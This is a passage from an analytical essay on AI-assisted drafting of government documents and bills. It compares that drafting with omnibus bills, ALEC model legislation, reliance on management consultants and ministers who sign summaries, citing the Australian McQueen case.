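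The 2026 findings of Narayanan's team and of Lijo, described earlier, don't give a rate either, because neither measured invented sources in a document as long as a government report.

Even a low rate of invented references matters when documents cite many sources. Suppose, for illustration, that a model invents one reference in a hundred. A paper with 67 references then has a 49 per cent chance of containing at least one. At one in a thousand, the chance falls to about 6 per cent, but a government with 200 such papers a year would still publish about 13 with an invented source. Reviewers would find one so rarely that they would have little reason to keep looking.

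The known cases are also a biased sample. A document could make the list only if it was public, cited its sources, and attracted a reader with the knowledge or motive to check them. Cabinet submissions, ministers' briefing notes and board papers are mostly confidential, and many have no references at all. The true number of approved documents with invented sources must therefore be higher than the known number, by an unknown amount. Readers are also most likely to notice papers in which most of the references are faulty, so the immigration paper, with 102 faulty references out of 148, is weak evidence of what a typical AI-assisted document contains.

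South Africa's Home Affairs department has appointed a law firm to review every policy document it has produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the department publishes the results, they will show how many of its papers contain invented sources, including papers no journalist has checked.

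## Bills that legislators neither wrote nor read

Long before ChatGPT, legislators were passing bills they had neither written nor read. This precedent supports the delegation view only if legislators kept some control and if a language model is similar enough to the party leaders, staff and lobbyists they relied on. Most research on this practice comes from the United States.

### How an omnibus bill is assembled

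An omnibus bill combines many measures that could have been separate laws, and members vote once on the whole. Congress produces such bills in two main ways. It is supposed to pass twelve spending bills a year, and when a deadline approaches with most of them unfinished, party leaders negotiate the unfinished bills as one package and add measures that might not pass alone. Congress can also use budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending changes by a simple majority. In reconciliation, each committee writes the part on its own subject, the budget committee combines the parts, and the leaders make late changes to win over the last few members.

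A member who dislikes one clause of a bill usually can't vote on it separately and has to decide whether it is bad enough to reject the whole bill. Members who have read a bill may therefore knowingly approve clauses they oppose as a compromise, which is a different problem from approving clauses they don't know exist. Such compromises are often how a divided legislature passes anything.

The economic stimulus of 2009 shows how little time members of Congress can have to read a bill. It ran to more than 1,100 pages, and Congress received the final version 13 hours before debate was due to begin and passed it 28 hours later, according to the publisher's description of Curry's *Legislating in the Dark* (2015). Assuming 200 words a page, because printed bills are widely spaced, and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, reading it through would have taken almost 15 hours without a break.

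### How members decide

James Curry, a political scientist at the University of Utah, studied the House by analysing legislation, conducting interviews and observing its work. He concluded that ordinary members lack the time and staff to study most bills, and get their information from party leaders and committee chairs, who can emphasise some provisions and obscure others. He first made the argument in his doctoral thesis, *Information Control* (2011), against scholars who thought House leaders were weak agents of their members.

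In the model described earlier, the effort needed to check was fixed. The leaders Curry describes can increase it by releasing the text late, so they control how hard their own work is to check. According to Washington Monthly's review of his book, Curry sees a tension between deliberation and partisan efficiency, and thinks Congress has probably gone too far towards efficiency.

Still, members share most of their leaders' aims, and a leader who hides a clause that makes members lose their seats will struggle to win the next vote. If their aims are close enough, following the leader can be a reasonable way for members to vote on a bill they haven't read.

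The law professors Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff from both parties, both chambers and several committees for *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman 2013). In their second article (Bressman and Gluck 2014), they found that who the drafters are, and how Congress organises their work, shape the details of a law more than the rules judges use to interpret it do. The nonpartisan lawyers of the House and Senate Offices of Legislative Counsel were the main drafters of the text, and there was a disconnect between text and policy. Nine per cent of respondents named individual constituents as significant drafters, and 9 per cent named academics. Bressman and Gluck also discuss contributions from lobbyists and agencies.

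With the work divided like this, perhaps nobody understands a whole law. Judges have long argued over whether Congress has any intention beyond the words it passes. Manning (2015) found the survey illuminating but replied that it left the reasons for doubting such an intention intact. If he is right, there was no shared understanding for AI drafting to destroy. But a committee could usually telephone a staff member or lawyer who could explain why a clause was there, and with AI drafting there might be no such person.

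Congress's staff had already shrunk. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that committee staffs were about 40 per cent smaller than in 1980. She said that staff numbers at Congress's three expert agencies, which cover research, auditing and budget estimates, had fallen by 45 per cent since the mid-1970s.

### The 2025 budget law

On 22 May 2025 the House passed a reconciliation bill of about 1,000 pages, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", by a single vote. One clause would have stopped states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI, with some exceptions. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote on 3 June that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had, the Washington Examiner reported. Two days later, while chairing a hearing on AI, she said she had thought she was voting on "taxes, energy, and border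 security", according to MeriTalk.

Particle's *GOP Lawmakers Admit Voting Blindly on ‘One Big Beautiful Bill’* reports that Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, made a similar mistake. Flood told his constituents he had missed a different clause, on judges' power to enforce contempt orders.

Nobody can check what Greene knew, and claiming ignorance is convenient once a vote has become unpopular. If she was telling the truth, her case is an unusually clear example of the gap between formal and real authority. The bill would have failed that night if she had voted against it, but by her account she did not know about the clause.

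Greene also complained that members get the full text very late, according to the Latin Times' *Marjorie Taylor Greene Admits She Didn't Read Trump Spending Bill*. The leaders' final changes did come late, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee had published its part of the bill, including the AI clause, about ten days before the vote. More time alone might not have helped her, because she had no reason to look for AI policy in what she took to be a bill about taxes and the border, and nobody she relied on mentioned it.

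PolitiFact reported that hundreds of state leaders objected to the clause, as did some members who had voted for the bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to The Markup (2025), and the clause never became law. The review process worked in this case, but about six weeks late and through a second chamber that had to vote on the same text.

### Compulsory reading time

A House rule gives members 72 hours with a committee's bill before they vote on it, but a simple majority can waive the rule. In 2012 Senator Rand Paul proposed a wait of one day for every 20 pages, which would have delayed the 1,100-page stimulus by 55 days. His Read the Bills Act would have gone further, requiring that each bill be read aloud in the chamber and that members who voted for it swear they had read or heard it.

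In 2009 John Conyers, then chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked what good it would do to read a 1,000-page bill without two days and two lawyers to find out what it meant. Much statutory text consists of instructions to replace one phrase in an existing act with another, so members learn very little from reading it straight through. In LegBranch's *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources*, Curry agrees that reading is "far from enough", because most members lack the technical knowledge to see what a proposal would do. He would rather give them their own expert staff.

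A long wait would also help opponents delay a bill until there was no time left to pass it, and Congress sometimes has to act within days. Legislators would probably treat a sworn statement as another formality and sign it after skimming the summary.

I think the better argument for a delay is that it gives outsiders time to read the bill. Lawyers, journalists and state officials found the problem with the AI clause, much as a law lecturer and news reporters found the invented sources in government reports. A wait for every 20 pages would also give drafters a reason to keep bills short, which matters more now that a chatbot can add 100 pages with almost no effort.

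### The enrolled-bill rule

American federal courts will not strike down a clause because members passed it without reading it. In *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), importers challenged a tariff law, arguing that the enrolled bill left out a section that both chambers had passed. The enrolled bill is the final copy that the presiding officers of the two chambers sign and send to the president. The Supreme Court held that once the officers have signed that copy and the president has approved it, judges must accept that Congress passed it. The court wanted to respect an equal branch of government, and it feared that nobody could rely on any statute if litigants could reopen how it had passed.

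The rule can protect a text that one chamber never approved. In 2006, because of a clerk's mistake, the House voted on a version of a budget bill that let Medicare rent certain equipment for 36 months. The Senate had passed a version that allowed 13 months, and the president signed that one. A federal appeals court dismissed a challenge the following year because the presiding officers had certified the bill.

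Under this approach, nobody could overturn a federal statute by proving that ChatGPT wrote it and no member had read it. Some American states let challengers use other evidence to show that a bill did not pass properly. Courts in a few countries have gone much further. In 2017 Israel's Supreme Court struck down a tax on owners of three or more homes because members had received the revised text during an all-night committee session and had no real chance to consider it. In July 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court stopped the Bundestag from holding its final vote on a heating bill that week, after an opposition member complained that he had too little time to study it.

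Those rulings protect legislators' chance to take part but do not require them to use it, and a court could hardly test whether 120 members had read a bill. Still, if a legislature received long AI-written amendments the night before a vote, judges in Israel or Germany would be more likely to intervene than judges in Washington.

### Model bills and who copies them

Legislators who read a bill may still have had no part in writing it. A model bill is a template that an interest group writes for legislators in many places to introduce. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published the largest count of these bills, after a two-year investigation by more than 30 reporters. They wrote an algorithm to compare known model bills with nearly a million bills from all 50 states and Congress, which they obtained from LegiScan, a legislative database. The comparison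 took the equivalent of 150 computers running for months (The Rural Blog, 2019).

The Center for Public Integrity reported that over eight years legislators copied at least 10,000 bills, about one in a hundred, almost entirely from model legislation. More than 2,100 of them became law. The center's own separate analysis found tens of thousands of bills with identical phrases. Some of the copied bills were benign. The Daily Beast mentions one that raised the penalties for human trafficking and another that made it easier for members of the military to vote. But a copied bill in Wisconsin cut compensation for pain and suffering.

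An algorithm that looks for copied wording will miss a bill that someone has rewritten. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Konstantin Kashin tried to solve this by training software to recognise the same idea as well as the same words. They estimated that between 1995 and 2013, legislators derived 10,370 bills and 1,573 laws from nearly 1,000 leaked proposals by one business lobbying group. Their count probably overlaps with the newspapers', so adding the two would count some bills twice.

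The best evidence on why legislators copy bills comes from *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014), which studies the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group in which companies and mostly Republican state legislators draft bills together. Legislators paid $50 a year to belong, and companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000. Besides model bills, ALEC supplied members with talking points, expert witnesses for hearings and answers to research questions, often within hours.

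Hertel-Fernandez obtained an internal ALEC list of 231 laws that states had based on its bills in 1995. The median state had passed three. He compared the list with a survey of state legislators from the same year. After allowing for ideology and business support, he estimated that a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy would pass about 14 ALEC laws, compared with about two in a state whose legislators spent the most.

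He then studied 1,236 legislators in ten states. Fifty-three per cent had introduced or sponsored at least one ALEC bill. Those with no committee leadership post, who usually have less help from staff, took about 17 per cent of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7 per cent for those with three or more posts. Conservatives copied far more than liberals, but about 36 per cent of the non-Republicans had used an ALEC bill. He also thinks that a lack of resources matters most for legislators who already agree with business, but the estimate behind this for individual legislators could easily be due to chance.

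The study covers one year and shows correlations, and ALEC compiled the list. Hertel-Fernandez checked the ten states and matched nearly all the entries to real laws, which addresses the concern that ALEC exaggerated. His quotations from legislators also support the explanation. In a 1981 fundraising letter, Lawrence Pratt of Virginia wrote that nobody could read more than 1,600 complicated bills in five weeks, and asked for $4,000 so that ALEC could hire someone to read them and report to legislators. ALEC would then have supplied model bills and also told legislators what other bills contained.

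These legislators had some control, since they chose ALEC, knew roughly what it stood for, and mostly agreed with it. But Patrick Hope, a Virginia Democrat, said that members of his progressive caucus introduced ALEC bills because they had heard only one side, and that a bill could become law before they found out what it did. So model bills support the delegation view for legislators who share the drafter's aims, but are evidence against it for understaffed legislators who don't.

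### AI drafts in Congress

In 2023 Ted Lieu, a California congressman, used ChatGPT to write a nonbinding resolution urging Congress to pay attention to AI. Transformer describes it as the first piece of federal legislation that he claimed AI had written. By August 2026, congressional staff and outside groups were sending the House Office of Legislative Counsel AI-written bills full of errors, according to eight current and former officials who have worked with the office and were interviewed for Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026). Realtid's *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel*, a Swedish retelling, quotes an adviser who said that repairing these bills often took longer than writing one from scratch.

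An ordinary reader would miss most of the mistakes. A bill that defines "state" as one of the 50 states can exclude the District of Columbia and Native American reservations from a federal programme. Wade Ballou, who ran the office from 2016 to 2024, said that models struggle to decide whether a sum of money should be a tax deduction, a credit, an exemption or a grant. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist, expected wrong references to the US Code to introduce "thousands" of errors into the law, according to MixNews' *ChatGPT и Claude всё чаще пишут законопроекты для Конгресса США* (2026).

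The office was already stretched. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that it prepared 30,494 bills in the 2023–24 Congress, of which members introduced 10,564. MixNews counts 61 lawyers in the office, so each would have prepared an average of about 500 bills over two years. In the first 60 days of the next Congress, the office received 5,623 requests, 72 per cent more than two years earlier. AI may not explain much of the rise, because Republicans had just won control of both chambers and the White House and had many bills to write. TaxProf Blog (2026) also sees the AI drafts as part of a decades-long decline in Congress's expertise.

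Warren Burke, who now runs the office, told a House hearing in March 2026 that any text by an outside author, human or computer, takes much longer to review and edit. A chatbot's draft is much like a lobbyist's in this respect, but chatbots let far more people send in drafts that look finished.

Members can introduce bills without going through the office's lawyers, and MixNews points out that a growing backlog could tempt them to do so with AI-written bills. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that House rules allow AI to edit or write legislative material. In June 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, published a summary of an amendment that still contained the words "Claude responded". Luna said her staff had used AI to correct a draft, and that a person had written the amendment itself. MixNews says nobody has yet identified an entirely AI-written text that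 either chamber has voted on.

### What detection studies have found

The Economist (2026) cites a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures in which 44 per cent of state legislative staff had used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20 per cent in 2024. That figure covers everything from letters to bills, so it doesn't show how many laws AI helped to write.

For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker ran the Congressional Record and every bill from the last two Congresses through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. He found that AI had largely written about 3 per cent of floor speeches and 26 per cent of "extensions of remarks", the written tributes and commentary that members add to the record. He also had Claude score the texts for ideology, and found that AI-written remarks were more socially progressive than others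 within both parties, by about 30 per cent of the gap between the parties. Bills showed a smaller shift in the same direction, which seemed to come from symbolic resolutions, and he found no effect on substantive legislation.

Decker's analysis is a first pass on a blog. He has withdrawn one result after finding an error, and he gives no figure for the share of bills that AI wrote. Finding no AI text in bills would also be hard to interpret. If the Office of Legislative Counsel rewrites an AI draft, as the council's drafting staff did in Porto Alegre, the AI's wording disappears and a detector would find nothing, but the AI's choices can survive.

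Two studies from 2026 looked at official documents other than bills. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on parliamentary texts from before ChatGPT and on AI versions of the same texts. They applied it to 4,209 written statements from the UK Parliament and 13,565 motions from the Swedish Parliament, all from 2021 or later.

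| Share of texts that the classifier flagged | UK, 2021 | UK, to April 2026 | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| At least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

Almost nobody in either parliament could have been using a chatbot in 2021, so the first column for each country shows how often the classifier wrongly flags text. The later figures are well above that. Suvanto and colleagues also searched for mentions of AI tools and found no text that disclosed using one. In the UK, ministers make written statements and officials usually draft them, so the British figures may reflect AI use in government departments more than among ordinary members.

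*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) used the AI-text detector Pangram on about 3,000 American and Chinese government documents. It found signs of AI writing in four of ten sources by 2026, including China's internet regulator, but none in its sample of US Federal Register documents. That sample ended in April 2026 and included only documents about AI, so it doesn't settle whether the Department of Transportation carried out its plan.

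### How far the precedents reach

AI may help legislators with unread bills more than it harms them. The leaders Curry describes have power because information is scarce, and a chatbot makes some of it easier to get. An aide who had asked one whether anything in the 2025 bill limited what states could do would probably have found the clause that Greene missed. Several Kansas legislators already have chatbots summarise a bill before a hearing or vote, according to KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026), although one, Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, insists on reading the testimony herself.

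Using a chatbot to review a bill works better for a specific question than for a general summary. A summary of 1,000 pages has to leave out nearly everything, and it may omit a clause that a member would have cared about. Members also know what their party leaders want and can allow for it, but they have no similar guide to what a chatbot tends to omit.

The main difference between ALEC's bills and chatbot-drafted ones is that people could find out whom ALEC served. Environmental groups criticised its bills, journalists traced them, and its members' names helped opponents guess what a bill was for. If a chatbot leans a certain way, nobody may have intended it, and there is no sponsor to expose. ALEC's influence was also concentrated among conservatives, so liberals had a reason to check it. Decker's result, if it holds up, suggests that a chatbot could shift both parties' texts in the same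 direction, in which case neither would have a reason to complain.

Sanders and Schneier hope that AI will free legislators from lobbyists. This fits Hertel-Fernandez's explanation that legislators copied ALEC's bills because ALEC made business-friendly bills easy to produce when others were hard. A chatbot makes a tenants' rights bill about as easy to draft as a landlords' one, which should help a junior member with a part-time aide. But lobbyists use chatbots too, and their advantage also comes from supplying witnesses, data and political support. One of the Kansas legislators, Nick Hoheisel, uses AI to find which other states have the same language in their laws, which makes copying easier.

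AI models may also reproduce lobbyists' text without identifying its source. They learn partly from published laws, more than 1,500 of which apparently derive from one group's proposals. A legislator who asks for a typical state law may get wording that an industry lawyer wrote decades ago. Hertel-Fernandez's method could test which effect is larger by comparing how much junior members copy from ALEC before and after their legislature gives them AI tools. The comparison would have to match ideas as well as wording, because a chatbot can rewrite a model bill in seconds.

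## Governments that rely on consultants for policy work

Government departments employ thousands of people, unlike the short-staffed legislators who copied ALEC's bills, but they still pay outside firms to do much of their thinking. Management consultancies such as McKinsey and Deloitte sell advice on strategy, organisation and finance. *The management consultancy effect* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) traces steady growth in governments' demand for this advice since the early 1990s. Consultants are a closer precedent for AI drafting than lobbyists, because the department chooses the drafter, pays for the work and puts its own name on the result.

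### Policy capacity and how a department loses it

*Policy capacity* is an institution's ability to analyse, draft and judge policy without outside help. The book chapter *Policy Capacity* defines it a little more broadly, as the skills and resources that governments bring to policy-making, and divides the skills into analytical, operational and political ones. A ministry planning a tax on sugary drinks needs analytical skill to estimate how far consumption would fall, operational skill to decide who will collect the money, and political skill to judge whether parliament will accept the tax. Analytical skill is probably the easiest of the three to buy from outside.

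Critics of consultancy describe a loop that runs roughly like this:

1. A department faces a deadline and hires a firm for a task that its own staff could have done.
2. The staff do something else. Experienced officials eventually leave, and their replacements have never done the task.
3. When the task comes round again, nobody in the department can specify it precisely or tell a good bid from a bad one.
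4. The department buys a bigger piece of work than before, and perhaps some help with supervising it.

Officials' loss of judgement matters more for sign-off than their loss of drafting skill. A minister who approves a consultant's plan relies on officials to judge whether it is good, and officials who have never written a plan will struggle to do so.

Consulting advice is hard to judge in any case. Economists call something a credence good if the buyer can't be sure of its quality even after using it, as with a car repair that may not have been necessary. Sturdy and colleagues put much consulting work in this category, and cite research that found little sign that clients systematically assess the results. They also draw on the management scholars Ernst and Kieser, who argue that managers hire consultants to feel in control of an uncertain situation, then hire them again when that feeling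 fades after the consultants leave.

### The case against consultancies in *The Big Con*

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, and Rosie Collington, then a doctoral student there, made the best-known recent case against governments' reliance on consultants in their book *The Big Con* (2023). The "con" is a confidence trick, not a crime, according to The Irish Times' *Mariana Mazzucato* (2023). Mazzucato thinks consultancies know less than they claim, and the summary on her website attributes the reliance to the illusion that they are objective sources of expertise.

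A government can lose the ability to do its own policy work even if its consultants are competent. Suppose a health ministry buys ten excellent reports in ten years, each a sensible purchase and better than anything its officials would have written. The ministry then has nobody who can write an eleventh report or judge whether it is excellent. According to Radanović (2024), in *Book review*, the central question of the book under review is what happens to an organisation's brain when "someone else is doing the doing".

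Mazzucato and Collington add that the damage extends to governments' confidence and recruitment. Mazzucato told the New Statesman (2023) that governments had "outsourced all the capacity", and the article describes governments that no longer believe they can govern. Able graduates join consultancies instead of the civil service, so departments compete with their own suppliers for recruits. According to its publisher, Penguin Random House, the book's case studies include the botched launch of the American health insurance website HealthCare.gov and governments' failures during the COVID-19 pandemic. These are serious failures, but a book that selects failures can't show how often consultants cause them.

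In *Consultants and the crisis of capitalism* (2023), Mazzucato and Collington say consultants should advise governments openly "from the sidelines". They object to governments putting consultants in charge and paying them regardless of performance.

### The defence of consultancies

Britain's National Audit Office, which checks government spending, has summed up the benefits of consultants as people (specialist skills), process (knowledge of how to approach a task) and perspective (an independent view). A hospital that negotiates a major building contract once in thirty years would waste money by employing a full-time expert on such contracts, while a firm that has advised twenty hospitals on them can reuse what it learned.

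The claim that consultants are independent is weaker. Sturdy and colleagues note that managers also hire consultants to make a decision look legitimate. *A consultancy habit?*, a University of Bristol briefing on their research, says that consultants rarely challenge the "hand that feeds them". An adviser who wants another contract may be independent of a department's internal disputes but still depends on the manager who will award it.

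A better defence is that governments create much of the demand for consultants. Many have cut or capped their permanent staff, assuming they could hire help when needed. A department with money but a cap on posts can't recruit an analyst, but it may be able to pay a firm several times an analyst's salary for the same work. Pay limits can have the same effect if they stop the department from matching what a specialist earns elsewhere. In these cases, banning consultants would leave the work undone. This explains how the loop starts, but it doesn't refute Mazzucato and Collington, because staff who have lost the skill will still lack it after the government lifts the cap.

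Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and Veronesi (2018) report that the British consulting industry's trade body, the Management Consultancies Association, has claimed that clients can expect £6 back for every £1 they spend on fees. The researchers tested the idea on English hospitals and found no such return.

### What English hospitals got for their money

England's National Health Service (NHS) is a good place to test these claims because hospital trusts, the public bodies that run its hospitals, report what they spend on consultants in their accounts. Sturdy and colleagues put the NHS's total spending on consultants at £313 million in 2010 and £640 million in 2014.

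The first study compared spending on consultants with unit costs at about 120 trusts over the four financial years from 2009/10 to 2012/13, allowing for differences such as size, teaching status and local prices. The University of Bristol's *Management consultancy and inefficiency in the NHS* summarises the results. Trusts spent an average of £1.2 million a year on consultants, and those that spent more tended to be less efficient. The estimated loss averaged £10,600 a year on top of the fees. Patients' ratings of their care were no better or worse. However, a third of the trusts in the heaviest-spending quarter became moderately more efficient.

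Sturdy and colleagues then used the same four years of data to ask whether spending on consultants led to more of it. They found that trusts that spent heavily one year tended to spend heavily the next, which they call "demand inflation". But their estimates seem to show the extra spending shrinking over time. An extra £100 of spending in one year went with an extra £52 to £59 the next and, if the ratio held, about £30 the year after. These figures exclude the general rise in spending across all trusts. A trust with a lasting need for outside help would also show this pattern, even if its earlier spending did not cause the later spending.

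The size of the efficiency loss is also unclear. A loss of £10,600 on fees of £1.2 million is less than 1 per cent. In the later article, every £550,000 spent on consultants was associated with a 1 per cent rise in one measure of costs and a 2 per cent rise in another, at trusts that relied heavily on outsourcing and on one type of private finance contract. The average trust in the sample had about 734 beds and spent about £391,000 per bed, or roughly £290 million a year, so a rise of 1 to 2 per cent would be about £3 million to £6 million. The difference between the two groups of trusts can hardly explain so large a gap.

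If the larger estimate were entirely due to the consultants, each £1 of fees would have added between £5 and £10 to the trust's costs. It seems more likely that something else raised both the fees and the costs. A trust planning a merger, for example, might hire consultants this year and have higher costs next year because of the merger.

The researchers tested the most obvious alternative explanation, that inefficient trusts are more likely to hire consultants. Past spending on consultants predicted later inefficiency, but past inefficiency did not significantly predict later spending. They also found no threshold below which spending on consultants helped. These checks make it less likely that the inefficiency came first, but they can't rule out a common cause such as a merger. Sturdy and colleagues say the association is "not absolute proof of causality". The hospital studies are decent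 evidence against the promised return of £6 for every £1 spent, but much weaker evidence that consultants do harm.

### Whether consultants replaced hospital managers

The same research group has also tested the idea that consultants "hollow out" the public sector by taking over the work of its managers. Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond hollowing out*, followed an average of 125 trusts a year over six years. If consultants replaced managers, trusts that spent more on consultants should have ended up with fewer managers, but they did not.

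Trusts with more managers spent more on consultants. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' explanation is that managers hire the consultants and may use them to extend their own influence, especially in hospitals, where doctors often outrank managers. Trusts spent less when a higher share of their managers worked in planning and internal advisory jobs, which involve much the same work as consulting.

In July 2018 Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and Veronesi, in *Policy & Politics authors call for a moratorium*, asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to stop the NHS from using management consultants until there were effective controls. Their later finding is more credible because it weakens an argument popular among critics of consultants like themselves.

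But the hospital evidence only partly answers *The Big Con*, because Kirkpatrick and colleagues counted managers and did not measure their skills. A trust could keep all its managers while they forgot how to write a business case. The trusts were also buying advice on running hospitals, which is different from drafting national policy. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that managers lose their jobs when consultants are hired, but leaves open whether they lose their skills.

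### What carries over to AI drafting

Loss of practice, which makes each later check harder, is the problem that carries over most directly from consultants to AI. AI may speed up this loss because it costs so little. Suppose a department's ten analysts are responsible for 40 policy papers a year, and the department can afford to have consultants write four of them. The analysts still write the other 36, whereas a language model could write the first draft of all 40.

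Dependence on consultants has also been visible because they are expensive. Researchers could study the hospitals because consulting fees have their own line in the accounts, and members of parliament can complain about the total, which The Irish Times put at nearly £1 billion for the British government in 2019–20. A chatbot subscription may cost the same whether officials use it to tidy a paragraph or to write an entire strategy, so a department could hand over most of its drafting with little change in its accounts.

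When consultants leave at the end of a contract, a department finds out what it can't do alone. Officials who rely on an AI model don't have to find this out, because the model is always available.

Governments depend on a small number of suppliers for both consultancy and AI. *Rethinking the Governance of External Consultancy in the Public Sector* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and Veronesi, 2025) cites studies in which repeat business makes up between 50 and 70 per cent of consulting firms' projects. Unlike with consultancy, a department can escape this dependence on AI suppliers by running a model on its own computers. It can then keep that version when the developer withdraws it, and store every prompt and draft. The paper lists secrecy on grounds of "commercial confidentiality" and firms' incentive to sell more work among the reasons why consultants are hard to hold to account. An in-house model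 would reduce both problems. It would not protect officials' skills, because they would lose as much practice as they would with a model run by a supplier.

The cases known so far don't show whether AI will replace consultants, junior officials or neither. Deloitte used AI in its faulty reports, so the government was relying on both consultants and AI. The US Department of Transportation lost thousands of staff before its plan for Gemini became public, but that doesn't show that Gemini replaced them. The hospital research gives some reason to think that junior officials are more likely to be replaced than consultants. If managers hire a well-known firm partly for its reputation, they will still have a reason to hire it when AI can produce the same report more cheaply. Junior officials' first drafts don't have that prestige, but officials learn to judge other people's drafts by writing their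 own.

### Whether lost capacity comes back

Spending on consultants can fall. The NHS spent £640 million on them in 2014 and, on the University of Bristol's figures, a little over £300 million in 2018–19, although the two totals may not cover exactly the same bodies. It then hired consultants again to help with COVID-19. The earlier fall doesn't show that hospitals had learned to do the work themselves, because they may have done less of it.

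The 2023 hospital study offers the best evidence that investing in staff helps. Kirkpatrick and colleagues estimate that trusts with one more internal adviser for every ten managers spend about 4.3 per cent less on consultants, or £65,300 a year at an average trust. But the result in their table fits one more adviser for every hundred managers much better, which at an average trust means one extra adviser rather than about nine. This matters to a trust deciding whether to rebuild its internal advice. On the University of Bristol's figures, a manager cost about £60,000 a year, so £65,300 would roughly pay for one new adviser but not nine. The estimate also compares trusts that had more of these advisers with trusts that had fewer, and doesn't follow a trust that lost its advisers and then replaced them.

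Sturdy and colleagues point out that many countries and public bodies work well without using many consultants. This shows that governments don't have to rely on them, but those that never lost their capacity are a poor guide to how long it takes to rebuild. Britain's Cabinet Office has published a Consultancy Playbook to help departments buy advice more competently. Sturdy notes that national auditors and parliamentary committees have repeatedly urged departments to plan for the skills they will need and to require consultants to pass on what they know. The repetition suggests that departments find this advice hard to follow when a supplier offers to do the work quickly.

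Rebuilding in-house skill could be harder in one respect after heavy reliance on AI than after heavy reliance on consultants. A department that stops using consultants can try to hire some of them, since they know how to do the work. If a generation of officials and consultants has learned to draft only by correcting a model, there will be fewer people to hire who can draft without one. The department would have to train its own, letting beginners spend weeks on drafts that a model could write in minutes.

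## What administrative law requires of an official who signs

It may be legal for a minister to sign a draft that the department can no longer judge. Administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers, sometimes requires the signer to consider the decision personally, and the legality of the signature then depends largely on how strictly courts interpret that duty.

Australian courts have examined this duty closely, mostly in immigration cases, because people facing deportation have good reason to sue. These rulings concern decisions about individuals, but the rules on summaries and draft reasons also apply when a minister must consider evidence or objections before approving a plan. None of the cases involved AI drafting.

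### Three ways of relying on officials

Boughey (2024), in *Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making*, describes three ways in which the law lets ministers rely on other people:

1. A minister can formally delegate a power, if the statute allows it, and an official then makes the decision.
2. An official can act on the minister's behalf where ministers could not practically do everything themselves. Lawyers call this the *Carltona* doctrine, after an English case of 1943 about the wartime requisition of a factory.
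3. A minister can decide personally but rely on a summary that officials wrote.

A minister who signs an AI-drafted paper usually makes the decision personally, based on a summary. Boughey, who once worked in government, remembers some ministers who asked pointed questions and others who seemed to "tick and flick", and the law has to cover both.

### The McQueen case

Joseph McQueen, an American citizen and former marine, had lived in Australia for 22 years. In November 2019 he lost his visa automatically after receiving a prison sentence for drug offences. Within nine days he asked the immigration minister to reverse the cancellation, sending a handwritten plea, letters from his partner and children, and other documents. More than a year passed before the minister's office asked for a decision to be prepared. By then McQueen had finished his sentence and spent six months in immigration detention.

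The minister, Alex Hawke, chose to make the decision himself, though he could have left it to an official. At about 10 a.m. on 13 April 2021 he received a ring binder at Parliament House in Canberra. According to the High Court of Australia's judgment in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), it contained a 13-page submission summarising McQueen's case, 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing him, and 213 pages of his letters and other material, but no draft reasons for granting his request.

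*Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2022), a Federal Court of Australia judgment, records that Hawke circled "consider personally" and "not revoke", and signed the draft reasons without changing them. "Sign here" tabs showed him where to sign. He swore that he made the decision at his home in Sydney at about 4.20 p.m. the next day, 30 hours and 20 minutes after the binder arrived. He had travelled from Canberra by car in between. The government's proof of the decision was a photograph of the signed page, in a binder lying open on somebody's lap beneath a steering wheel. Nobody explained who took the photograph or why. McQueen heard the result almost two weeks later.

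Hawke gave no affidavit about what he had read, so the judges had to infer it. He had made no marks on the papers, the summary looked like a substitute for the letters, and the place to record his decision came before the reasons in the binder. The trial judge, Craig Colvin, estimated that reading and considering the letters would have taken at least an hour. He concluded that Hawke had read only the submission and the draft reasons, and the government eventually accepted this.

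Those reasons stated twice that Hawke had considered McQueen's representations and supporting documents. The Federal Court did not think he was being dishonest. He had probably treated the summary as equivalent to the letters, as had the official who drafted the statement. But Hawke had signed a statement about his own reading that was written for him in advance, and the High Court did not accept that it was accurate.

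### Why the courts disagreed

Colvin rejected the argument that Hawke had rubber-stamped the decision, finding that Hawke had read the draft reasons and agreed with them. But Colvin ruled the decision unlawful because Hawke had considered only the department's account of McQueen's case.

Three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed. When a minister decides personally, the person affected loses the right to have a tribunal reconsider the decision, so McQueen's letters were his only chance, and he could not add to them or explain them. The judges also said the letters were meant to persuade, and a reader might react differently to a father's handwriting than to a few lines under an official heading. They held that, because Parliament had let the minister choose to decide personally, the minister also had to consider the letters personally.

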